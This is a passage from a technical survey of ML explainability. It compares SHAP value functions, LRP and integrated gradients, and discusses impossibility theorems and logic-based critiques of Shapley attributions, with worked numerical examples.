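| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Both versions of LRP did far better than integrated gradients, even though only integrated gradients is implementation invariant. So implementation invariance alone doesn't make a method useful on a transformer. It is less clear which version of LRP is better. CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out on SST, which You et al. take as a sign that AttnLRP's softmax rule introduces errors. But leave-one-out is a doubtful standard, since it misses the importance of words that can substitute for one another, and on IMDB it did less than half as well as either LRP version in the deletion test.

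Treating the attention weights as constants helped most in BERT's middle and later layers. You and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation fails when several words have large but similar attention scores, because small changes don't reveal the effect of removing one of them. They propose handling a whole attention block as a single component, which would leave fewer steps to chain together, but they have not yet built such a method.

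## What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

Shapley scores depend on what replaces an absent feature. Researchers have disagreed about this choice since 2019, mainly because of how it affects the scores when features are correlated.

Most of the disagreement concerns three value functions. In the formulas below, $x$ is the input whose prediction we want to explain, $S$ is the set of known features and $\bar S$ is the set of absent ones.

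- Single reference: $v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$. Each absent feature takes its value from the reference $r$.
- Marginal SHAP: $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. The absent features take their values from the background data, whatever the known features are, and the outputs are then averaged.
- Conditional SHAP: $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The average covers only cases that match the input on the known features.

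Suppose a model uses age and years in work, and the input is a 60-year-old who has worked for 35 years. If age is treated as absent, a method with a single reference replaces it with one fixed age, such as 40. Marginal SHAP uses the ages of everyone in the background data, including 20-year-olds. Conditional SHAP uses only the ages of people who have worked for 35 years.

Marginal and conditional SHAP agree when features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very simple model to show how they differ otherwise. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model ignores. Both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the value functions and scores are:

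| | Neither known | Only $x_1$ known | Only $x_2$ known | Both known | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single reference (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

Marginal SHAP gives all the credit to $x_1$, and conditional SHAP gives half to each feature. Their value functions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. In conditional SHAP, knowing that $x_2$ is 1 implies that $x_1$ is 1 too, so the expected output rises to 1 even though the model never uses $x_2$. Each row contains the unique Shapley values for its own value function, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which row to use.

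Even "marginal" can mean either drawing all the absent values from the same row of the data or drawing each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of $f = x_1 x_2$, where the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. With both features absent, the starting point is ½ if their values come from the same row and ¼ if they are drawn separately.

### Credit for features the model ignores

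Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional SHAP because it can give a large score to a feature the model doesn't use. In their example, the model is $f = y^2$, and the data also contain a feature $x$. Nearly every row is $(x, y) = (1, 1)$ or $(1, 2)$, in equal numbers, so the average output is about 2.5. One very rare row is $(5, 5)$, with an output of 25. Knowing that either feature is 5 is enough to identify this row, so whichever feature is revealed first raises the expected output by about 22.5, and the other adds nothing. SHAP averages over both orders, so each feature gets about 11.25, although the model ignores $x$.

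This doesn't contradict Shapley's dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, and learning $x$ changes the value function here. Sundararajan and Najmi want the axioms to hold for the model itself. They prove that, for a given reference, the single-reference Shapley value is the only method that meets a list of such conditions. One condition is that if the model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score.

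Conditional SHAP can also break that condition. One example is $f = 100x + y$ with three equally common rows $(x, y)$, which are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (1, 0), $y$ has a score of about +16, but at (1, 1), where $y$ and the output are both higher, its score is about −8. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, so it is a sign of a high output.

The same problem appears in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi used data on 442 patients to train a model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features. They used Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the model kept only body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP still gave credit to the seven unused features, while the single-reference method gave them zero.

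Some of that credit came from estimating the conditional averages using only patients with exactly the same values. Few patients share a precise blood measurement. If every value in a patient's row is unique, any one feature identifies the patient, and all ten features get the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data caused this, even for features as different as BMI and sex. Accepting near matches helped, but the scores then depended on how near a match had to be. The experiment is good evidence that conditional SHAP credits unused features, but the sizes of those scores are a poor guide to what a better estimator would give.

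Kumar and colleagues point out that conditional scores also depend on which columns count as features. Suppose A and B are independent coin flips and the model returns 1 only if both are 1. When both are 1, each gets a score of ⅜. Adding C, an exact copy of B, to the dataset raises A's score to 5/12 and gives B and C ⅙ each. B and C together now get ⅓, less than B got alone, although every prediction is the same. Marginal SHAP avoids this if the model ignores C, because C then gets zero and the other scores don't change.

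This also explains a failure of linearity that Sundararajan and Najmi report. They score $y^2$ with $y$ as the only feature, which gives $y$ 22.5, and then score $y^2 + x$ with both features, which gives $y$ 13.25. If both features are included every time, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires.

### The causal argument for marginal SHAP

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal SHAP in three steps:

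1. The aim is to explain how a program's inputs affect its output, whatever causes what outside the computer.
2. The inputs are distinct from the real features that they record, so someone can change one input and leave the others alone.
3. The effect of an input is therefore what happens when we set it to a value and let the other inputs vary as they usually do.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for setting a variable, as opposed to observing it. In that notation, the argument concludes that

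$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

which is marginal SHAP's value function. Lundberg and Lee had treated this average as a convenient approximation to the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues reply that it was the right quantity all along, and that efforts to replace it with better conditional estimates are mistaken.

The conclusion follows if one accepts the first step. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and argues that conditional SHAP is unsound. For a linear model $\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the conditional score of $x_1$ is

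$$\beta_1\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\, x_2\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\beta_2\, x_1$$

If the model ignores $x_1$, then $\beta_1 = 0$, but $x_1$ still gets a score of $\rho\beta_2 x_1/2$. Rozenfeld shows that the conditional scores are the average of two sets of causal scores, one that assumes $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and one that assumes the reverse. Rozenfeld therefore argues that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation.

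That objection applies only if the scores are supposed to be causal. Conditional SHAP scores can also be read non-causally, as how much learning each feature would change our best forecast of the output. A feature the model ignores can be informative in this sense, just as a wet umbrella is evidence of rain.

Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models on simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity. Marginal SHAP came closer to the true scores than conditional SHAP, but they defined the true score as the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. For a linear model this is exactly the marginal SHAP score, so conditional SHAP could not have come closer. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019), the first paper to extend KernelSHAP to dependent features, has the opposite problem because its tests measure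 accuracy against the conditional scores. Both sets of tests show how accurately software computes a chosen score, but they can't settle which score to choose.

### Impossible inputs

The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it runs the model on combinations of values that never occur. Rozenfeld, who defends the method, gives the example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset where the third feature is always the product of the first two. For the input (2, 3, 6), marginal SHAP will keep the 2 and the 3 but replace the 6 with values from other rows. The model has learned little about such inputs, but its outputs on them affect the scores.

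As a result, marginal SHAP can give different scores to two models that always agree on real data. In the copied-feature example, $3x_1 - 2x_2$ gives the same output as $f = x_1$ because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. For the input (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of +1.5 and $x_2$ a score of −1 in the new model, while conditional SHAP still gives each ¼. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, regard this as a reason to prefer conditional SHAP, which gives the same explanation to any two models that agree on the data. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the two models use their inputs differently.

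Frye and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data. In 99% of 10,000 rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, which was 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual data points, classified every row correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP had a far lower error rate.

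Marginal SHAP made these errors because it mixes values from different rows, which breaks the correlations between features and creates new outliers. This is strong evidence that marginal SHAP can fail to show what is unusual about a data point, but weaker evidence that its scores misdescribe the forest, since they are calculated from outputs the forest does return on mixed rows.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a theoretical version of the objection. It considers functions that are constant on each cell of a grid, when all the data lie on the diagonal. For every such function that matches the model's prediction for the input being explained, there is another that gives the same outputs as that function on the data but has the same marginal SHAP scores as the model. A reader who knows the prediction therefore learns nothing more from the scores about how the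 model behaves on real inputs.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) also warn, in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, that under either approach a developer can build a model whose scores hide its reliance on a protected feature.

Rozenfeld considers impossible inputs a practical problem, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly. Kumar and colleagues think neither side has a good answer and call the choice a catch-22.

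### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal SHAP is better for explaining a particular model, and conditional SHAP is better for learning about the data.

For their example of explaining a model, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional SHAP scores, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

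The arithmetic guaranteed this result. The log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so a feature's marginal score equals the drop in log odds when the feature moves to its mean. If a coefficient is 0.5 and an applicant is 2 units above average, the score is +1 and the log odds drop by 1. The experiment still usefully illustrates the problem with conditional scores, since an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature the model doesn't use. But it doesn't show that marginal SHAP would give equally good advice for a model with interactions, or that applicants could make the changes.

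Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso model and ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP score. Ranking by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional SHAP gives the dropped genes some of the credit.

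Marginal SHAP gave a similar benefit when it explained an elastic net instead of a Lasso model, recovering more of the true genes. Elastic net is a relative of Lasso that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while the calculations for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop.

Frye and colleagues provide further evidence that conditional SHAP describes the data. They trained a random forest to predict people's LSD use from their use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of those drugs. The original forest's conditional scores closely matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each drug to the retrained models.

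Giving credit to features that a model doesn't use can be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues used a linear model without BMI to predict deaths among 25,535 participants in a US health survey. Conditional SHAP still gave BMI a score because BMI correlates with features in the model, such as waist circumference. The same approach could reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers removed, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can do this too.

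The choice of value function may matter less to the people who read the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Shapley value functions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, and found that none made the reviewers' decisions more accurate.

### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Some researchers want the scores to reflect real-world causes, which neither marginal nor conditional SHAP does. *Causal Shapley Values* uses the value function $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, as Janzing and colleagues do, but applies "do" to the real features instead of the program's inputs. Setting one feature can then change others, so the analyst needs to know something about which features cause which.

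One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each degree adds 100 rentals. Winter days are normally 10 degrees colder than the annual average, but today is a mild one, only 4 degrees colder, so the model predicts 400 rentals below average.

| Method | Season | Temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | −400 |
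| Conditional SHAP and causal Shapley values | −500 | +100 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | −1,000 | +600 |

Marginal SHAP would give the same explanation for an autumn day with the same temperature, even though that temperature is mild for winter and cold for autumn. Causal Shapley values give the season credit for its indirect effect through temperature. Here they equal the conditional scores, but they would differ if the causal direction were reversed. For a model that predicts hotel occupancy from the season and ignores temperature, conditional SHAP still gives temperature some credit because it is a clue to the season. Temperature's causal Shapley value is zero because changing the temperature would not change the season.

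The last row of the table uses the method from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), which averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom but doesn't require a complete causal graph. In the rental example, the season must come first, so it gets the full −1,000 for a typical winter day, and temperature gets +600 because today is 6 degrees milder than a typical winter day.

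*Asymmetric Shapley values* applies the method to a model that predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Age, sex, race and native country had to come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, so only one in every 495 possible orders was allowed. Sex had a fairly small score under conditional SHAP but the largest score under this ordering, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. Whether to credit sex or occupation depends on the question, and a fairness auditor might reasonably want both sets of scores.

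A drawback of giving up symmetry is that the scores can depend on the order the analyst declares, even when neither input affects the other. *Causal Shapley Values* considers XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If both inputs are independent coin flips and the output is 1, each input gets a Shapley value of ¼. If the analyst declares that $x_1$ comes first, the asymmetric scores become 0 for $x_1$ and ½ for $x_2$, even if $x_1$ has no effect on $x_2$. XOR is also a counterexample to the claim in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) that symmetric and asymmetric scores are identical under marginal SHAP, though the claim holds when the model has no interactions.

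*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* argues that asymmetric Shapley values never credit a cause for what it contributes jointly with its own effects. Its method, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of to the features. This separates a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. However, the analyst must supply the graph, and a wrong arrow would lead to wrong scores.

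### Estimating conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP requires estimating a separate conditional average for every set of known features, whereas marginal SHAP only needs rows of background data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares two general approaches.

One approach is to generate plausible values for the absent features and average the model's outputs. The analyst can draw these values from similar rows in the training data, assume a formula for their distribution, or train a generative model. The other approach is to train a regression model to predict $f(x)$ from the known features alone. This works because the average of $f(x)$ given the known features is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error. The analyst can train a separate regression for each set of known features or one regression for all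 sets.

Olsen and colleagues found that assuming a formula for the feature distribution gave the most accurate scores when the formula was nearly right. When the distribution is unknown, as it usually is, they recommend a generative model or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. Regressions are often slow to train but then produce explanations quickly, while the sampling methods are the reverse.

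Yeh and colleagues prove that a regression flexible enough to achieve the best possible fit to the training data reproduces the averages over exact matches, which brings back the equal scores from the diabetes example. They propose a different value function, joint baseline, which accounts for both the model's output and how common each combination of values is.

Recent work has made separate regressions much more practical. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) use TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets that can make predictions for a new table without further training. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests. In the others, it was slightly less accurate than the best method but much faster. Because they ran the computation for every set of known features, they could test only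 datasets with few features.

Many users never choose a value function, because their software has a default. KernelSHAP computes marginal scores, while TreeSHAP's original rule gives scores between marginal and conditional ones. Kumar and colleagues note that the original rule cannot give a nonzero score to a feature that the trees don't use. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal averages by default. Sarpong and Commey recommend that any paper with Shapley scores state its value function.

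## What have theorems shown that the scores cannot tell you?

People who read attribution scores often want to know whether a feature matters for a prediction and which way to change it. The fever example showed that the scores can be a poor guide to what to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method with two common properties can guarantee avoiding such failures unless we already know something about the model.

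The problem appears even with one feature. Let $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, with the input $x = 1$ and a reference of 0. The output is 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness must give $x$ a score of +1. But the slope, $3 - 4x$, is −1 at the input. Raising $x$ to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.88, and lowering it to 0.9 raises the output to 1.08. The model $f(x) = x$ also gives $x$ a score of +1 at the same input and reference, but its output rises with $x$. A reader can't tell the two models apart from the score alone.

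### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. "Linear" here means only that, if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients for reasonably smooth models.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading the scores as a hypothesis test. The user has two possible descriptions of how the output depends on a feature near the input, such as "rising" and "falling", and chooses between them using only the scores. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when that is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the description. Under the theorem's assumptions,

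$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A perfect test would get 1 for both. A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets ½ for both, and one who always answers "falling" gets 0 for one and 1 for the other. So no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

There are two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. One distant training example or an all-black reference image is usually enough.
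- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever the behaviour near the input, the class must include models that behave that way there and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs satisfy this if they are large enough, because they can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces.

The proof starts with a model that has a single feature. By completeness, the feature's score is $f(x) - E[f(X)]$, where the average is over the background data. That average depends partly on the model's outputs far from the input, and in a rich model class we can change those outputs as we like.

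For example, the model $f(x) = x$ has a score of +1 when the input is 1 and the reference is 0. A second model can be identical between 0.9 and 1.1 but have a score of −5, if its output is 6 at 0 and falls in a straight line to 0.9 at $x = 0.9$. Changing the output at 0 can produce any other score. For several features, we add up one such function per feature, and linearity gives each feature the score of its own function.

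So some rising model and some falling model have the same scores. A rule that uses only the scores must return "falling" with the same probability $h$ for both. Its sensitivity is then at most $h$ and its specificity at most $1 - h$, which gives the inequality.

A score of zero is no safer to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that study, because a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, and the proof only works for features with more than a few possible values. But effects can cancel for yes-or-no features too. If the sickness score were 0 instead of 2 for a patient with both symptoms, fever and cough would each get a Shapley value of $(5 - 5)/2 = 0$, yet removing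 either symptom would raise the sickness score from 0 to 5.

DeepLIFT also falls outside the formal theorem, because its scores depend on how the network computes its function. The counterexamples still apply, because in a network that sums a separate branch for each feature, summation-to-delta forces each feature's score to equal the change in its branch's output. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP to future work. They expect a similar result but would need a different proof.

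The gradient passes a version of the same test when the neighbourhood is small enough. It can then always distinguish a model whose output barely responds to a feature from one whose output responds clearly (a sensitivity and specificity of 1). It has no such guarantee for larger changes. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail however small the neighbourhood is, because their comparison inputs stay fixed.

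An earlier theorem by Hidde Fokkema and colleagues showed that methods whose scores vary continuously with the input can indicate the wrong change to an input near a model's decision boundary, where the right direction of change switches. It is narrower than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which applies at any input.

### How often do the signs disagree?

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first calculate this for a family of very simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. They state that the score and the slope have opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time if the average of $X^n$ over the background data is between ½ and 1.

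The proof also requires the background data to average zero, which the theorem does not state. Suppose $n = 2$ and the background data have mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The score is then $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, about 30% of the time. With a single reference of 0.8, which satisfies the stated condition, the score is $0.36a - 0.2$ and the signs differ only about 2% of the time. The score is a much better guide to the slope when the reference is close to the input.

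Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks trained on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria, and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts and explained 20 test examples per network. To see how a network actually behaved, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and reran the network. On images, they did this for ten randomly chosen pixels.

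In the recourse task, the user has to say whether raising the feature gives a higher output than lowering it, and answers yes if the score is above a threshold. In the spurious-feature task, the user has to say whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, and answers yes if the absolute score is above a threshold. The team tried 40 thresholds to trace the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

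SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing.

The recourse test puts SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage. Even in a linear model, the sign of a SHAP score depends partly on whether the feature is above or below its average. For example, the saver's second investment scored −10,000, although putting more money into it raises the predicted capital. A rule that uses only the score would get this wrong, but dividing the score by the feature's difference from its average would recover the weight exactly. This may also explain why integrated gradients usually did worse with the average as its reference than with each feature's minimum. With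 the minimum as the reference, the sign of the score depends only on the average slope, because no feature can be below its minimum.

Still, people do read scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues took the rule from published work that uses SHAP and integrated gradients to decide which features to adjust for fairer outcomes. Their theorem also covers more sophisticated rules, including ones that use the feature's distance from the average. The experiments show that a common way of reading SHAP scores fails on real networks, but they don't show that every way would fail on them.

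The image results are harder to interpret. A single pixel usually has little effect, and the SHAP software approximated its scores by blocking out groups of pixels. Although the changes were small, even the gradient did no better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks for tabular data were simpler, which would make the gradient more informative there. They also mention that with smaller changes the output sometimes did not move, because of limited numerical precision.

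### Asking the model directly

Someone who wants to know how the output responds to a feature can change the feature and run the model again. In the example with $3x - 2x^2$, two extra runs, at 0.9 and 1.1, show that the output falls as $x$ increases over that range.

Checking that a feature has no effect anywhere in a range takes more runs and requires some limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and we want to detect a change of 0.01 in the output as the feature rises by up to 0.05. If that change occurs, the output differs from its original value over a stretch at least 0.01 wide, which is a fifth of the range. Each randomly chosen value has at least a one-in-five chance of landing there, so 11 runs will detect the effect with a probability of at least 91%, and they can't give a false alarm if the feature has no effect.

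Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. The number of runs required rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, with the same limits as above, they estimate that reaching over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. Other methods search for the mask or blur that changes the output most. These take less computation, but it is unclear which tasks they are guaranteed to work for.

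The limit on how fast the output can change would not solve this problem for SHAP, because the theorem's counterexamples can satisfy it too. Knowing more about the model does help. If we know that the model is linear, we can use its SHAP scores and the background averages to work out exactly how it responds to each feature that differs from its average.

The theorem concerns something SHAP isn't defined to measure. For $3x - 2x^2$, a score of +1 still correctly measures the rise from the reference to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first state their task precisely and then look for a method that performs it.

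### Features that a prediction does not need

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses logic to define whether a feature matters to a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set; otherwise it is irrelevant. If a model computes the OR of two features whose values are 1 and 0, the first feature alone guarantees an output of 1, so the second is irrelevant.

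We can also find the relevant features by looking at which sets of features could change the prediction if we altered their values. Some of these sets are minimal, meaning that the prediction could no longer change if we left any one of their features unaltered. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal set.

Their main example is a decision tree with four features that can each be 0 or 1. It returns 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The input is (0, 0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. Fixing $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ at 0 guarantees this output for either value of $x_1$. If any of the three is free to change, the output can become 1. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {2, 3, 4}, and feature 1 is irrelevant.

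To compute the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang average the output over all inputs that match the known features, treating all 16 inputs as equally common. The features are then independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree, and switching between them would not avoid the problem. The average output depends only on whether feature 1 is known and on how many of the other three are:

| Known among features 2, 3 and 4 | None | One | Two | All three |
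| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 unknown | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Feature 1 known | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Added by feature 1 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

In a random order, feature 1 is equally likely to arrive after none, one, two or all three of the others. Its score is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{3}{16} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} + 0\right) = \tfrac{11}{64} \approx 0.172$$

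The other three features each get $-23/192$, or about −0.120. The four scores add up to −3/16, which is the output, 0, minus the average output, 3/16. The irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

$x_1$ gets a positive score because the tree can return 1 only if $x_1 = 0$, so learning that $x_1$ is 0 doubles the expected output, from 3/16 to 3/8. The score correctly reflects that push towards 1, which the other three features then outweigh. The same reasoning applies to the simpler example of 1 OR 0. When outputs are averaged over all four inputs, the irrelevant second value gets a score of −⅛, because a 0 there makes an output of 1 less likely if the first value is unknown.

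Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence. They argue that feature 1 plays no part in keeping or changing the prediction, so giving it the largest score misleads readers about which features matter. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they point out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had promised a score of zero for any feature with no influence on the prediction.

Whether SHAP breaks that promise depends on what "influence" means. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero only if a feature adds nothing to any group of features, and feature 1 adds something to most groups. Changing feature 1 can also change the tree's output for other inputs, since the tree returns 1 for (0, 1, 0, 0) but 0 for (1, 1, 0, 0). So SHAP satisfies the axiom, but the axiom guarantees less than a reader might assume from the promise.

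To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang went through all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, with all 16 inputs for each. Their percentages count functions for which a problem occurs on at least one input. Dividing their counts by the total number of inputs gives much lower figures:

| Problem | Share of functions | Share of inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 75% |
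| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The rankings here use absolute scores. Neither column measures how often the problems occur in practice, because most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that no one would train a model to produce. The problems also occur with more than four features. For example, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* proves that for any larger number of features there is a function with an irrelevant feature that no other feature outranks.

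The same paper extends the argument to models that predict quantities. It treats two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold, and then defines sufficient sets as before. One of its examples has two features and the following outputs:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1 = 0$ | −5 | 3 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. The average output is 0 with neither feature known, 1 with only $x_1$ known, 2 with only $x_2$ known, and 1 with both known. The score of $x_1$ is therefore $[(1 - 0) + (1 - 2)]/2 = 0$, and the score of $x_2$ is $[(2 - 0) + (1 - 1)]/2 = 1$. The relevant feature scores 0 because its two effects, $+1$ and $-1$, cancel.

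The paper constructs similar examples with continuous features, including models whose output changes at a limited rate and models that are differentiable arbitrarily many times. The problem therefore occurs even without sudden jumps in the output.

### Scores based on sufficiency

Marques-Silva and Huang originally concluded that Shapley values were fundamentally flawed as explanations. In later work with Olivier Létoffé, they blame the value function instead and keep the Shapley formula. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe the replacement:

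$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature gets credit when adding it turns an insufficient set of features into a sufficient one. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure voters' power, giving a voter credit when their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

In the four-feature tree, a set is sufficient once it contains features 2, 3 and 4. Whichever of these is added last gets the full credit of 1. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each has a corrected score of ⅓. Feature 1 never completes a sufficient set, so its score is 0. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.

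With this value function, a feature's exact score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. The scores also don't depend on which numbers stand for the classes. SHAP needs such numbers to calculate an average output, and that average makes little sense if the classes are, say, three species of flower.

Correcting the scores loses some information. The corrected scores always add up to 1, so they don't show how far the output is from a comparison output, and they are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction.

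The corrected scores are also hard to compute. According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the value functions they use are at least as hard to compute as the usual one. Létoffé and colleagues report that no fast exact algorithm is known for the scores.

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) presents nuSHAP, an approximate method that samples random orders of the features, as permutation sampling does for ordinary SHAP scores. Proving that a set of features is sufficient for a complex model's prediction can take too long, so nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs. It counts a set as sufficient if every sampled input with the same values for those features has the same prediction. This takes time proportional to the number of features times the number of inputs. A feature that is irrelevant within the sample always gets a score of exactly zero,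 even when the score is estimated.

However, if few inputs in the sample match on the known features, a set can look sufficient only because the sample contains no counterexample. Exact matching caused the same problem for conditional SHAP in the diabetes data, where all ten features could get equal scores.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and MNIST, using the same sampled inputs for both tools. They measured how well the tools' rankings of the top five features agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the most weight to the highest ranks. The average agreement was 0.84 on a dataset with four features, about 0.2 or less on several datasets with more than 40, and 0.00 on MNIST. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is fair for most of the larger datasets but not for the smallest ones, although rankings of only four features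 overlap a good deal by chance.

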